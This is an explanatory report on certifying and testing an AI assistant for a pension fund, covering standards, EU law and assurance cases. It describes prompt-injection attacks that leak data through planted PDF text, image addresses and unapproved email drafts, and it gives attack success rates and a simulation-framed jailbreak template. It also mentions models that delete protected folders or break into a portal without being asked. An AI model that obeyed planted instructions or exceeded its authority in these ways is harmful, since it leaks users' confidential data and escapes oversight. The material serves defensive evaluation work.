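An EUCC certificate's assurance level depends on the grade of vulnerability analysis. It is "substantial" for the first two grades and "high" for the other three. "High" therefore describes how hard the evaluators looked for vulnerabilities. An EUCC certificate rated "high" for a document store's encryption gives no information about the assistant that searches the store.

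The scheme covers what happens after certification more fully. A certificate normally lasts at most five years, and its holder has to monitor the product for vulnerabilities, analyse their effect and report on them. Evaluators can also examine the supplier's patching procedure as part of the certification, so that urgent fixes don't have to wait for a complete re-evaluation. This works for identifiable software faults. It is harder to apply when a new wording makes a model follow instructions in a PDF, because the fault isn't in a particular line of code and retraining the model to resist the wording may change how it responds to everything else.

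EUCC covers products, but many assistants are hosted services. The customer of a hosted assistant can't check which version is running, and the supplier can change the model, the filters and the standing instructions without the customer installing anything. The EU's cybersecurity agency drafted a separate scheme for cloud services, EUCS, in 2020, and member states then spent years disputing its terms. Under a scheme for services, assessors could examine how a supplier controls changes and who can read customers' data, but their test of a model would be out of date once the supplier replaced it.

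The fund could avoid part of this problem by running a certified gateway between the assistant and the fund's data. The gateway would enforce the scopes and keep a log on the fund's side, whatever model the supplier used. But it could control and log only the traffic that passed through it. ShadowLeak's requests left from OpenAI's servers, so a gateway could have limited which emails the assistant read but not where their contents went.

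### What FIPS 140-3 validates

Common Criteria doesn't assess the inherent quality of cryptographic algorithms, as ISO/IEC notes in Part 1, and leaves that to the schemes that use it. A supplier may therefore also present a FIPS 140-3 certificate. FIPS 140-3 applies to cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data, creates keys, calculates hashes and signs records. Accredited laboratories test the modules, and NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security validate the results. US federal agencies must use validated modules when they protect sensitive information with cryptography, and private buyers often ask for them too.

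FIPS 140 has four security levels. Level 1 requires approved algorithms and correct operation, and the higher levels add protection such as seals that reveal tampering and hardware that erases its keys when someone opens it. These levels are unrelated to the seven evaluation assurance levels (EALs) in Common Criteria.

A validated module in the pension fund's assistant could encrypt the stored access tokens, protect connections to the mail service and calculate the hash chain for the log. A thief who copied the disk couldn't read the tokens without the keys, and an investigator could rely on the hashes. The validation covers only the module, though. Even if the module works correctly, the orchestrator could still print an access token in an error message or give the model a tool it shouldn't have.

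FIPS validation also does not protect against prompt injection, because the validated module would encrypt a stolen fee quote sent to the attacker's server just as it encrypts any other request.

A supplier that describes its product as "FIPS validated" should provide a certificate number that the fund can look up on NIST's website, whereas "FIPS compliant" may only mean that the supplier uses approved algorithms. The certificate lists the module's version and the systems on which the laboratory tested it, and many modules have to run in a particular mode for the validation to apply. The fund should ask which of the assistant's functions call the module, since software often includes more than one cryptographic library.

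Many suppliers still quote certificates under the previous standard, FIPS 140-2. Under NIST's transition schedule, these stayed active only until 21 September 2026 and then moved to a historical list. Federal agencies shouldn't choose a module on that list for a new system, but they can keep using one in an existing system after assessing the risk. The change of status doesn't mean anyone has broken the encryption. For a new assistant, the fund should ask for an active FIPS 140-3 certificate and check the version again whenever the supplier updates the module.

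## Which other standards and laws apply?

The pension fund is more likely to receive an ISO certificate or an accountant's report about the supplier than a Common Criteria certificate for its assistant. To use such a document, the fund has to know whether the assessor examined the supplier's organisation, its software development process or the application itself.

| Standard | Subject | Who checks | Evidence | A threat it leaves untouched |
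|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001 | How an organisation manages information security | An accredited certification body | Certificate and a list of the controls in use | Hidden instructions in a manager's PDF |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages AI | An accredited certification body | Certificate and a list of the controls in use | A promoter's invented fee score |
| SOC 2 | A service company's controls | An independent accounting firm | Report with the auditor's tests and findings | Private facts in search queries |
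| NIST SP 800-218 and 218A | How a supplier develops software and AI models | Usually the supplier itself | A written statement, if the buyer requests one | An analyst who overlooks an extra recipient |
| IEC 62443-4-1 | How a supplier develops industrial products | A certification body | Certificate for the process | A document store that the fund labelled wrongly |
| SLSA | How a build system produced a piece of software | The buyer's own tools | Signed record of the build | A harmful tool description from the genuine publisher |
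| OWASP ASVS | A web application | Any competent tester | Test report | A false fee, correctly displayed |
| OWASP AISVS | An AI application | Any competent tester | Test report | An injection worded in a way the tester didn't try |

### Audits of the supplier

ISO/IEC 27001 sets requirements for an information security management system, which is the set of policies, roles and reviews an organisation uses to find and treat its risks. The 2022 edition lists 93 controls, and the organisation must explain which ones it uses and why in a "statement of applicability". A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year. If the certificate's scope includes the team that runs the assistant, it gives the fund reason to believe, for example, that the supplier's former employees lose their access.

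ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, applies the same approach to AI. Auditors check that the supplier assesses the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people. They can confirm that someone considered prompt injection and signed off on the risk. But the standard sets no maximum attack success rate, so two suppliers with very different rates could both be certified.

A SOC 2 report follows criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over several months. Type 2 is more useful to the fund because it lists the tests and any failures. The fund should also check which duties the report leaves to customers and whether it leaves out subcontractors, such as the company that hosts the model.

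OpenAI already had a SOC 2 Type 2 report for its business products when Radware found the ShadowLeak vulnerability in 2025. The auditors may not have missed anything, because the criteria don't require them to test an assistant with hostile email. Beard argues in *OWASP AISVS 1.0* that governance documents alone don't prove that AI controls work. He works for LRQA, which sells penetration tests of AI systems, but ShadowLeak supports his point.

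### Standards for developing and building software

NIST SP 800-218, the Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF), describes practices such as protecting source code, reviewing it and dealing with reported vulnerabilities. SP 800-218A, from 2024, extends them to generative AI and recommends that developers include threats such as poisoned training data and stolen model weights in their threat models. NIST doesn't certify anyone against either document, so the credibility of a claim to follow them depends on the records supporting it.

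IEC 62443-4-1 was written for suppliers of industrial control systems, but much of it suits any software. It requires an up-to-date threat model for each product and tests that try to defeat the planned defences. An independent body can certify a supplier's development process against the standard. The certificate doesn't show how well the supplier applied that process to this assistant, so the fund should request the assistant's own threat model and test results.

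SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) addresses tampering between the source code and the finished program. At its first build level, the supplier provides a record of how it built the software. At the second, a hosted build service signs the record, and at the third, the service also protects the build from interference by other builds. The fund's tools can then check that a connector package matches its record before anyone installs it.

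This check works only for software the fund receives. Most connectors run on the supplier's servers, where the fund can't inspect the program that answers its requests. If the currency converter's supplier deliberately wrote a tool description to collect fee quotes, SLSA would show only that the description came from that supplier.

### Testing the application with AISVS

OWASP's Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS) contains about 350 requirements for web applications, on topics such as login, access tokens and escaping. A tester could use it to check whether the fund's report viewer turns the model's text into safe HTML. The Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS) extends the approach to AI systems. It has 191 requirements in 12 chapters, including one each on agents, MCP and logging.

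Each requirement belongs to one of three levels. OWASP recommends at least level 2 for most production systems and lists regulated industries among the uses for level 3. A pension fund could therefore justify level 3 for an assistant that reads the fund's mailbox, although level 2 may be enough for one that searches only the public web.

Requirement C9.4.3 reads: "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule." The tester finds the schedule, notes the fingerprint of the current credential and checks again after the next rotation is due. The fingerprint should have changed, and the mail service should refuse the old credential. However, the requirement doesn't set a maximum interval, so a supplier that rotates its credentials every ten years could pass. The test report should state the interval.

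Requirement C10.1.1 covers the software for MCP connectors and includes "rejecting tampered or unsigned builds". To test this, someone tries to install two copies of the connector's package, one with a single character changed and one unchanged but without a signature, and checks that both installations fail.

An April 2026 draft of the agent chapter, *Orchestration and Agentic Action*, adds "per-execution budgets" for time, simultaneous activity and levels of delegation. The tester can set up a website that generates new links forever and check that the assistant stops at its limit. The orchestrator has to enforce the budget, so a spending cap at the network gateway wouldn't satisfy the draft.

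The chapter on MCP also covers the fund's main worry. According to Beard, it requires tool responses to be screened for indirect prompt injection before they reach the model. A tester can run a connector that returns planted instructions and check in the orchestrator's log whether the screen stopped them. A pass shows that the screen caught those instructions, but Nasr, Carlini and colleagues defeated such detectors by adapting their attacks, so the report should also state how many attempts the tester made and whether the tester could adjust them.

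OWASP doesn't issue certificates, so "AISVS compliant" can mean anything from a supplier's own checklist to months of independent testing. The fund should ask who ran the tests, at which level, and which requirements the tester marked as failed or not applicable. The fund also needs the version, because requirement numbers can change between releases. OWASP therefore recommends references that include the version, such as "v1.0-C9.4.3".

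### The Agent Control Standard

Testers use AISVS to examine an assistant, whereas the Agent Control Standard (ACS) specifies how separate software can control one while it runs. ACS is meant to let companies apply the same policies across different agent frameworks (OWASP GenAI Security Project, *Agent Control Standard (ACS)*). Fogel (2026, *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents*), whose company, Pillar, is a founding contributor, dates the public release of version 0.1.0 to 27 May. On 2 September, OWASP announced that the standard had been donated to its generative AI security project.

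The May 2026 text of the *Agent Control Standard* defines messages between an assistant and a "Guardian Agent", which can allow, refuse or change the assistant's actions. At the pension fund, a session would go as follows:

1. The orchestrator and the guardian exchange messages stating which parts of the standard they support.
2. At each defined point, called a hook, the orchestrator reports to the guardian. The minimum set covers the start and end of the session, the user's message or other trigger, each tool call, each tool result and the final answer.
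3. The guardian replies with one of five verdicts: allow, deny, modify, ask or defer. For the email to address X, it could deny the call or remove the extra recipient.
4. The step joins a hash chain.

These functions belong to a mandatory core. Several others that the fund needs are in optional profiles:

| Profile | What it adds | Use at the pension fund |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance | The origin of each piece of data | Enforcing label rules like those in FIDES |
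| Audit | A hash of each request's full content | Showing that someone removed address X from a record |
| Inspect | A list of models, connectors, tools and data stores | Refusing a session that includes an unapproved connector |
| Inspect-Dynamic | A notice when that list changes during a session | Noticing that a connector has gained a tool |
| Trace | Events in common monitoring formats | Sending the assistant's activity to the fund's security team |
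| Crypto | Digital signatures | Checking who sent a message |

A product that supports only the core of the standard could truthfully claim to follow it, but the guardian would have no way to distinguish the manager's text from the analyst's. The product's hash chain would also cover details of each step, but not necessarily the content of the request. The fund should therefore ask which profiles the product supports.

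The fund would still need its own hash of tool descriptions, even with the Inspect-Dynamic profile. The required inventory entry for a tool gives its name, version, provider and capability, but not its description, so a publisher could rewrite the description without changing the version number or triggering a notice.

The guardian also depends on the orchestrator to report every action, so it does not detect images that the report viewer loads by itself. The orchestrator declares its own profiles too, so the fund has to test them by attempting forbidden calls.

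The roadmap in the *Agent Control Standard* repository describes version 0.1 as a public preview and schedules a working agent that supports the deny and modify verdicts for version 3. A supplier should therefore be able to demonstrate those verdicts in its own product. Buyers also need to check which project a supplier means, because Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* is a separate project with the same abbreviation.

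### NIST's unfinished overlays

NIST SP 800-53 is a large catalogue of security and privacy controls, mainly for US federal systems. An overlay selects and adapts controls from the catalogue for one kind of system. In August 2025, NIST released a concept paper for AI overlays covering generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers (NIST, 2025). The single-agent overlay would suit the pension fund's assistant best.

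NIST has not published that overlay. On 2 December 2026, its project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still offered only an annotated outline from January, which covers predictive AI, such as a system that estimates credit risk. In October, NIST changed the project's abbreviation from COSAiS to COSIS to comply with the order on "Super Intelligence", but this added no controls. A supplier can map its product to SP 800-53 itself, but it can't yet claim to meet a NIST overlay for agents.

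### European standards for AI security

ETSI, a European standards organisation, published EN 304 223 in December 2025. It is based on a UK government code of practice and sets out 13 principles covering an AI system from design to disposal. Developers have to test systems for security before release, and operators have to log system and user actions. The pension fund would be an operator, so it would have some of these duties even if it bought the assistant ready-made.

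EN 304 223 is a finished but voluntary standard. The European Commission didn't request it for the AI Act, so a supplier that follows it isn't legally presumed to comply with the Act. It works best as a baseline to put in a contract.

prEN 18282, the standard meant to support the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, is still a draft. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC opened it for comment in May 2026, and the German enquiry ran until 15 July, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). At the October conference in Rome, the proposed Common Criteria profile for AI still referred to it as a draft.

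CEN and CENELEC's draft standard *Artificial intelligence* (2026) is for high-risk AI systems, though suppliers of other AI systems can use it. It covers only security problems specific to AI and leaves ordinary computer security to other standards. It requires developers to identify threats and weaknesses, choose measures to address them, and test those measures. If a technique isn't reasonably attainable, a supplier can use an alternative but must justify it in its documentation.

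The draft defines indirect prompt injection, and the definition matches the attack through the manager's PDF. But the clause on generative AI takes up about a page at most, while the measures against other kinds of attack fill about eleven. It is unclear whether the draft covers source poisoning, because its scope describes data poisoning as manipulation of training data, but its definition includes "poisoning of data used during inference or retrieval processes". Testers might have to plant pages like the promoter's if the wider meaning applies, but could ignore such pages otherwise.

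The draft defines cybersecurity as resilience against malicious third parties, so it largely doesn't cover models that exceed their authority without an attacker's involvement. An example is a model breaking into a statistics portal on its own initiative, as OpenAI's did in Australia.

Commenters may have raised these points already, but the first edition of prEN 18282 might not address them if CEN and CENELEC apply a temporary rule they introduced to speed up work on AI standards. The rule lets them skip the final vote after a positive enquiry and deal with comments in the next version (CEN and CENELEC, 2025).

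### What European law requires

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, output or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Under the 2026 amendments, this requirement and the logging duty in Article 12 apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems.

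Under Article 25, an organisation that makes an AI system high-risk by changing its purpose takes on the duties of a provider. If the fund used its general-purpose assistant to screen job applicants, the fund, not the assistant's supplier, would have to show that the system meets Article 15.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers "products with digital elements", which include software. Most of its requirements apply from 11 December 2027, but manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026. If a supplier learns at 9:00 on a Monday that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its desktop assistant, it must send an early warning by 9:00 on Tuesday and a fuller notification by 9:00 on Thursday. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix becomes available.

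These reports go to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. A flaw that only researchers have exploited doesn't trigger the duty to report. EchoLeak would probably not have triggered it, because Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack.

How much of a hosted assistant the Act covers depends on how the supplier delivers it. An assistant that customers use only through a browser is generally a service, and the Act doesn't cover it as a product. If the supplier sells a desktop or mobile app that can't work without the supplier's own servers, the Act covers both the app and the server software it needs. A connector that the fund installs on its own computers is also a product if someone supplies it commercially.

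From December 2027, manufacturers also may not sell products with known exploitable vulnerabilities, subject to a risk assessment. It's unclear how authorities will apply this to prompt injection. Every current language model is vulnerable to it to some degree, so a literal reading could keep all these assistants off the market. A more workable reading would apply the rule to flaws in the surrounding software, such as a viewer that loads images from any server.

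Some products covered by the Cyber Resilience Act are also high-risk AI systems. If such a product meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements and the manufacturer documents this, it counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act. Article 15's accuracy and robustness requirements still apply.

The Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied to most occupational pension funds in the EU since January 2025. It requires them to manage the risks from their technology suppliers and keep a register of the contracts. Those contracts must state, among other things, where the supplier processes data and how the fund gets it back. This gives a fund a legal reason to ask for the subprocessor list and notice of changes, even when the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act don't apply.

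### Matching threats to tests

For most of the fund's threats, a relevant test exists, but it covers only part of the problem:

| Threat | Relevant tests | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| A manager's PDF makes the assistant put a fee quote into an image address | ASVS for the report viewer; AISVS for screening and tool permissions; the prEN 18282 draft for indirect injection | Attacks nobody tried |
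| Search queries reveal private facts | AISVS for limits on what each tool may do | What an observer can infer from several harmless queries |
| A promoter's pages distort the comparison | The prEN 18282 draft, if its poisoning tests include retrieved pages | Whether the note's conclusion is right |
| A thief copies an access token | ASVS and AISVS for token handling; SOC 2 Type 2 for the supplier's own controls | Tokens held by other connector suppliers |
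| A connector changes after approval | SLSA and AISVS for installed packages | Programs on the connector supplier's servers |
| One of the supplier's employees reads the fund's files | ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2 Type 2 | Subcontractors outside the audit |
| The assistant oversteps its task with no attacker | AISVS for approvals, budgets and a way to stop the assistant | Ways around the controls that the tester didn't think of |
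| Someone alters the log | AISVS for logging; Common Criteria, if the log is within the certified product | Events the orchestrator never recorded |

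## How can a developer show that the assistant is secure enough?

The available standards provide tests for some of the threats the fund faces, but none covers the fund's particular combination of model, connectors and permissions. To argue that the whole assistant is secure enough, the developer has to combine the partial results in an assurance case, a structured argument that links a security claim to its evidence. Here "the developer" means both the supplier and the fund's engineers, because the fund chooses the connectors and settings.

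An assurance case has five parts:

- **Claim:** what the developer believes is true of the system, and under which conditions
- **Argument:** why the evidence supports the claim
- **Evidence:** proofs, settings, test results and records
- **Assumptions:** what the argument takes as true without testing it
- **Defeaters:** doubts that would undermine the case if they proved right

A defeater is a reason to doubt an assurance case's claim, evidence or argument. The claim would be false if text from the document store turned up on an outside server. The evidence would be out of date if the testers had used last month's software. The argument would have a gap if they had planted attacks only in PDFs but analysts also open spreadsheets. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) describes eliminative argumentation, in which a team builds and checks a case by trying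 to eliminate its defeaters. Engineers often draw the case as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, which splits a claim into smaller claims until each one rests on evidence.

### A case for the document store

Suppose the claim is that nothing from the document store reaches an unapproved destination. The fund first has to list the approved destinations: the report viewer, the log, the companies that run the document store and its connector, the company that hosts the model, and any address the analyst has approved for one exact email. The model's host is easy to forget, but the orchestrator sends it every document the assistant reads. The claim has to cover summaries and encoded text as well as copies.

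The argument relies on the fund's two separate sessions and divides the claim by route:

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The private session can't reach the web | Tool list, gateway settings, and attempts to connect from inside the session | A software update makes its own network requests |
| Nothing passes from the private session to a web session | Separate memories, and a search for planted marker phrases | The analyst types a confidential figure into a web session |
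| The report sends nothing out | The viewer's content policy, and test reports with remote images | Someone opens an exported copy in a word processor |
| Email goes only to approved addresses | A proof of the approval rule, and tests of the monitor | The analyst approves a message without reading it |
| The connector's supplier keeps the files to itself | The contract, the subprocessor list and a narrow scope | The supplier sends files to a second AI service |

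This argument works only if the table includes every route. The fund can make that easier to check by having the gateway block all connections from the private session except those to the mail service, the document store and the model's host. Engineers then have three connections to examine. The report viewer runs in the analyst's browser, so it needs its own restrictions.

Each kind of evidence fills a gap left by the others. A design proof can cover everything the model might write, but it applies to a simplified description of the system. Configuration checks show whether the real system matches that description, for example whether the access token lacks permission to share files. Tests can reveal mistakes in both the proof and the checks. Monitoring can catch later failures, for example by detecting a marker phrase in outgoing traffic, though it would miss the phrase if the model had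 encoded it.

The proof also has to match the claim. Dongol proves that approving the exact email is secure, but the proof only compares the assistant with a twin that ignores planted instructions. In one of Dongol's examples, the assistant plans to post a secret report on a public status page, and planted text makes it email the report instead. This counts as secure because the plan would have revealed the report anyway. The fund's claim would be false whether the assistant posted or emailed the report, so the fund has to check separately that the assistant's plans don't publish private documents.

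The weakest link is the analyst's approval of emails, because the author of a PDF can try to produce an email that looks normal to a busy analyst. The supplier's contract is also weak evidence, but the PDF's author can't exploit it. The fund could strengthen the approval step by having the orchestrator refuse any recipient who doesn't already have access to the documents used. The claim would then depend on correct access lists instead of the analyst's attention.

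### Testing the whole assistant

Testers should begin by writing down what the attacker knows. If the attacker is a fund manager who can practise on the same commercial product, testers need a working copy of the assistant, along with its standing instructions and tool descriptions. They also need to be free to change their attacks after seeing the results.

The testers also need the complete product. VentureBeat reports that an adaptive attacker succeeded in 7.03% of single attempts against Claude Opus 4.8 in a coding environment, and in 2.09% after Anthropic added its safeguards. The fund would learn little about its own assistant from either figure, because that assistant has different connectors and permissions. Its testers should use the real mail service and document store, with test accounts, invented documents and outside addresses that the fund controls.

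Testing should include subtle attacks. *AgentCanary* (2026), which tests agents in working software environments, reports that surrounding attack instructions with ordinary text about the task makes them harder to notice but often less effective.

Testers should record usefulness and false refusals in the same runs as attack success:

| Measure | What the fund counts |
|---|---|
| Attack success | Attempts that send a marker phrase to an unapproved address |
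| Joint success | Successful attacks in which the analyst also gets a usable note |
| Usefulness | Correct notes, with and without an attack |
| False refusals | Harmless tasks that the assistant blocks or abandons |
| Needless approvals | Harmless actions that interrupt the analyst |

*ContextLure* (2026) reports joint success, which matters because an analyst who receives a good note has less reason to suspect an attack. The fund can measure false refusals with innocent documents that resemble attacks, such as an invoice demanding payment or the security team's warning about prompt injection.

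The counting method can change the result. *INFUSE* (2026) reported an average attack success rate of 19.6% when a language model judged the runs and 15.4% when fixed rules did. In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026), the models tried to delete a protected folder, something inside it or a folder above it in an average of 12.9% of runs across 50 prompts, but the flag that the test software set during data collection put the rate at only 1.21%. The fund should therefore settle its definition of a leak before testing and keep the raw logs so that someone else can recount.

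Averages can also hide the most serious cases. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested attacks that plant text in documents that models use to write compliance paperwork. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded 10.7% of the time on average, but those meant to steal data succeeded only 2% of the time, so other kinds must have succeeded more often than the average. The researchers didn't check whether the models' ordinary output was correct, so a model that produced useless documents could still have scored well.

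### The US hijacking tests and their successors

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, published an early example of adaptive testing in January 2025. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests on AgentDojo with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to the benchmark's attacks. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks on a random selection of AgentDojo's office tasks, then measured them on the remaining ones to see whether they worked beyond the tasks used to develop them. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing one. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's travel, chat and banking settings.

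CAISI then repeated attacks aimed at five goals, ranging from sending an innocuous email to stealing files, deleting them and demanding a ransom. The average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. CAISI recommends reporting each goal separately, because even a rare theft of all a user's files does more damage than frequent harmless emails.

These results are now dated, and methods are still developing. In January 2026, CAISI (2026) asked the public for better ways to measure and improve the security of agents. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a much larger test, which CAISI helped analyse. It was a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, an attack usually had to cause a harmful action and keep any sign of it out of the assistant's final answer.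 That condition is relevant to the pension fund because its analyst mainly sees the finished note.

The participants successfully attacked every model, with success rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even for Opus 4.5, they found at least one successful attack in 13 of the 37 scenarios included in the results. Overall, attacks succeeded more often against agents that used tools (4.82%) than against coding agents (2.51%).

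CAISI's 81% is for its best attack, while the competition's rates include every failed experiment by every participant, so these figures don't show that attack success fell from 81% to 0.5%. The participants had advantages that most real attackers lack, such as seeing the conversation so far and knowing the exact tool call they had to cause. But they could attack in only one turn, so the results don't cover an attacker who sends the analyst a series of emails.

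Dziemian and colleagues also reran 2,679 successful attacks from the competition on all the models. Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, but none of those that had worked on Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, worked on Opus 4.5. A tester who relies on attacks that work on weak models may therefore record no successes against a strong model that is still vulnerable to other attacks.

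Gray Swan, the competition's host, repeated the competition several times up to August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Gray Swan has since started a three-week public bounty for attacks on production agents, including the software around the model. The bounty is closer to what the fund needs to test, but it still doesn't include the fund's connectors and settings.

### What a clean test result can prove

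If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a success rate of 1% and 100 attempts, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

The same reasoning gives an upper bound on the success rate when every attempt fails. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of 300 attempts all failing would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A tester who sees this result can therefore put a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the rate. Dividing three by the number of attempts approximates this bound.

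| Attempts, all failed | Upper bound on the success rate | Chance of at least one success in 100 further attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 129 | 2.3% | 90% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 6,000 | 0.05% | 5% |

*Agent-Fence* used at least 30 runs to decide whether an agent was exposed to a kind of attack. The Decoder reports no successful attack on Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. The second row applies to those scenarios if they count as independent tests.

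The formula can also help the fund assess the weakest part of its case. Suppose outsiders plant instructions in 20 documents a year, 5% of those documents lead to a bad approval request, and the analysts approve one bad request in ten. Each document then has a 0.5% chance of causing a leak, and the chance of at least one leak in a year is 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 9.5%. The fund can check the one-in-ten figure with its harmless test requests, but even if the analysts reject all 30, the first row of the table shows that they might still approve nearly one bad request in ten.

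Real attempts are rarely independent, because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. When some scenarios resist almost every attempt, repetition helps the attacker less than the average success rate suggests. The Decoder reported that strong attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If the attempts were independent, the rates for ten and a hundred would be 38% and 99%. GPT-5.6 Sol shows the same pattern. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes success rates of 3.1% for one attempt and 20.0% for 15, where independence would imply 38% for 15.

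The system may also change during a test. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* reports two runs of 150 attempts each on the same hosted model, with the same prompt, on the same day. The attack succeeded twice in one run and 14 times in the other. Chance alone would rarely produce such a large difference, so a single run of 150 was a poor guide to the model's behaviour even on that day.

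An attacker who learns is a bigger problem, because their chance of success rises as they find better attacks. In the competition, attacks that had beaten a Claude or GPT model succeeded at least half the time when researchers reran them on the same model. A fund manager who rehearses before sharing a single PDF could therefore have a 50% chance of hijacking the model, far above the average rate for all attempts. Participants also found methods that worked widely. One template, which presented the task as a simulation with its own control panel, needed only small changes to succeed in 21 scenarios and against nine models.

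For the same reason, the 95% bound applies only to attacks like those the tester tried. Willison (2026) discusses a case in which 6,000 attempts failed, and says this doesn't guarantee that a more sophisticated attack would fail. He still advises against production systems in which an injection could do irreversible damage. The fund can rely more on tests of the monitor's fixed rules than on any attack success rate for the model.

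### When to reopen the case

An assurance case applies to one version of the assistant in one configuration, so the fund should decide in advance which changes make parts of the case out of date.

| Change | What becomes doubtful | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| New model or reasoning setting | How often planted text produces bad requests, and how convincing they look | Adaptive attacks, ordinary tasks and fake approval requests |
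| New standing instructions | The model's resistance and its false refusals | The same attacks and ordinary tasks |
| New tool or tool description | The list of routes out | Forbidden calls, and attacks that use the new tool |
| Wider scope | Which documents an attack can reach | Access to excluded files, and the label on each new folder |
| New kind of source, such as spreadsheets or calendar invitations | The list of attackers, and how the orchestrator labels their text | Attacks planted in the new format |

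A newer model isn't necessarily safer. The blogger cozypet points out that Anthropic described Claude Opus 4.8 as somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 in several settings, including against prompt injection. A model's configuration may also matter. In the reruns by Dziemian and colleagues, attacks succeeded against Kimi K2 30% of the time with reasoning mode on and 35% with it off.

The fund wouldn't have to redo the whole case for the document store if it switched to a new model, because the private session would still have no tool for reaching the web and the gateway would enforce the same rules. The fund could keep that evidence and concentrate on email approval. A new tool could weaken the argument more, because it might add a route that the original table doesn't include.

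The fund should also reopen the case after a leak, an unexplained alarm, a bad approval or the publication of an attack that works on a similar product. Since a hosted model can change without notice, the fund could run a small, fixed set of attacks every night. A sudden rise in successful attacks would be a reason to investigate, but having none succeed would show only that the model still resists those old attacks.

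### Does an assurance case encourage wishful thinking?

People who set out to prove that a system is secure tend to look for evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, raised this problem of confirmation bias in a 2011 critique of safety cases, which have the same structure as security cases. She argued that analysts should instead try to show that a system is unsafe.

In 2006, for example, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official inquiry found that the people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case had largely assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and that they had missed serious fire hazards.

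Supporters of assurance cases reply that independent challenge and a record of counter-evidence reduce the bias. The Nimrod case shows that appointing an independent adviser isn't enough, because the inquiry criticised the project's adviser for failing to check the work properly. The fund's reviewer therefore needs access to the working system, time to attack it and the authority to stop its release. The developer should set the pass marks before testing begins and record every successful attack, including those it has since fixed. Anthropic's case for Claude Code's automatic mode, for example, would have to include Rehberger's successful attacks as well as the outside firm's result of 0.00%.

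Language models could help find doubts that the developer has overlooked. Researchers already use them to generate defeaters, and *LLMs as Judges* (2025) explores using them to review whole cases. But a long list of trivial doubts can look like a thorough challenge, so a person still has to decide which ones matter. A model that reads suppliers' documents for the review is open to prompt injection. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, 5% of the attacks meant to suppress information succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5.

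A good reviewer should notice that the fund's case covers only email that the assistant sends, although the private session can also save email drafts without approval. Planted text could make the assistant save a draft that contains a hidden extract from a memo and has a stranger's address among the recipients. If the analyst later sent that draft from the mailbox, it would bypass the approval screen. The fund could fix this by letting the assistant save only plain-text notes outside the mailbox. It should then record the gap, the fix and the test that confirmed the fix, so that nobody later restores the draft feature without reopening the case.
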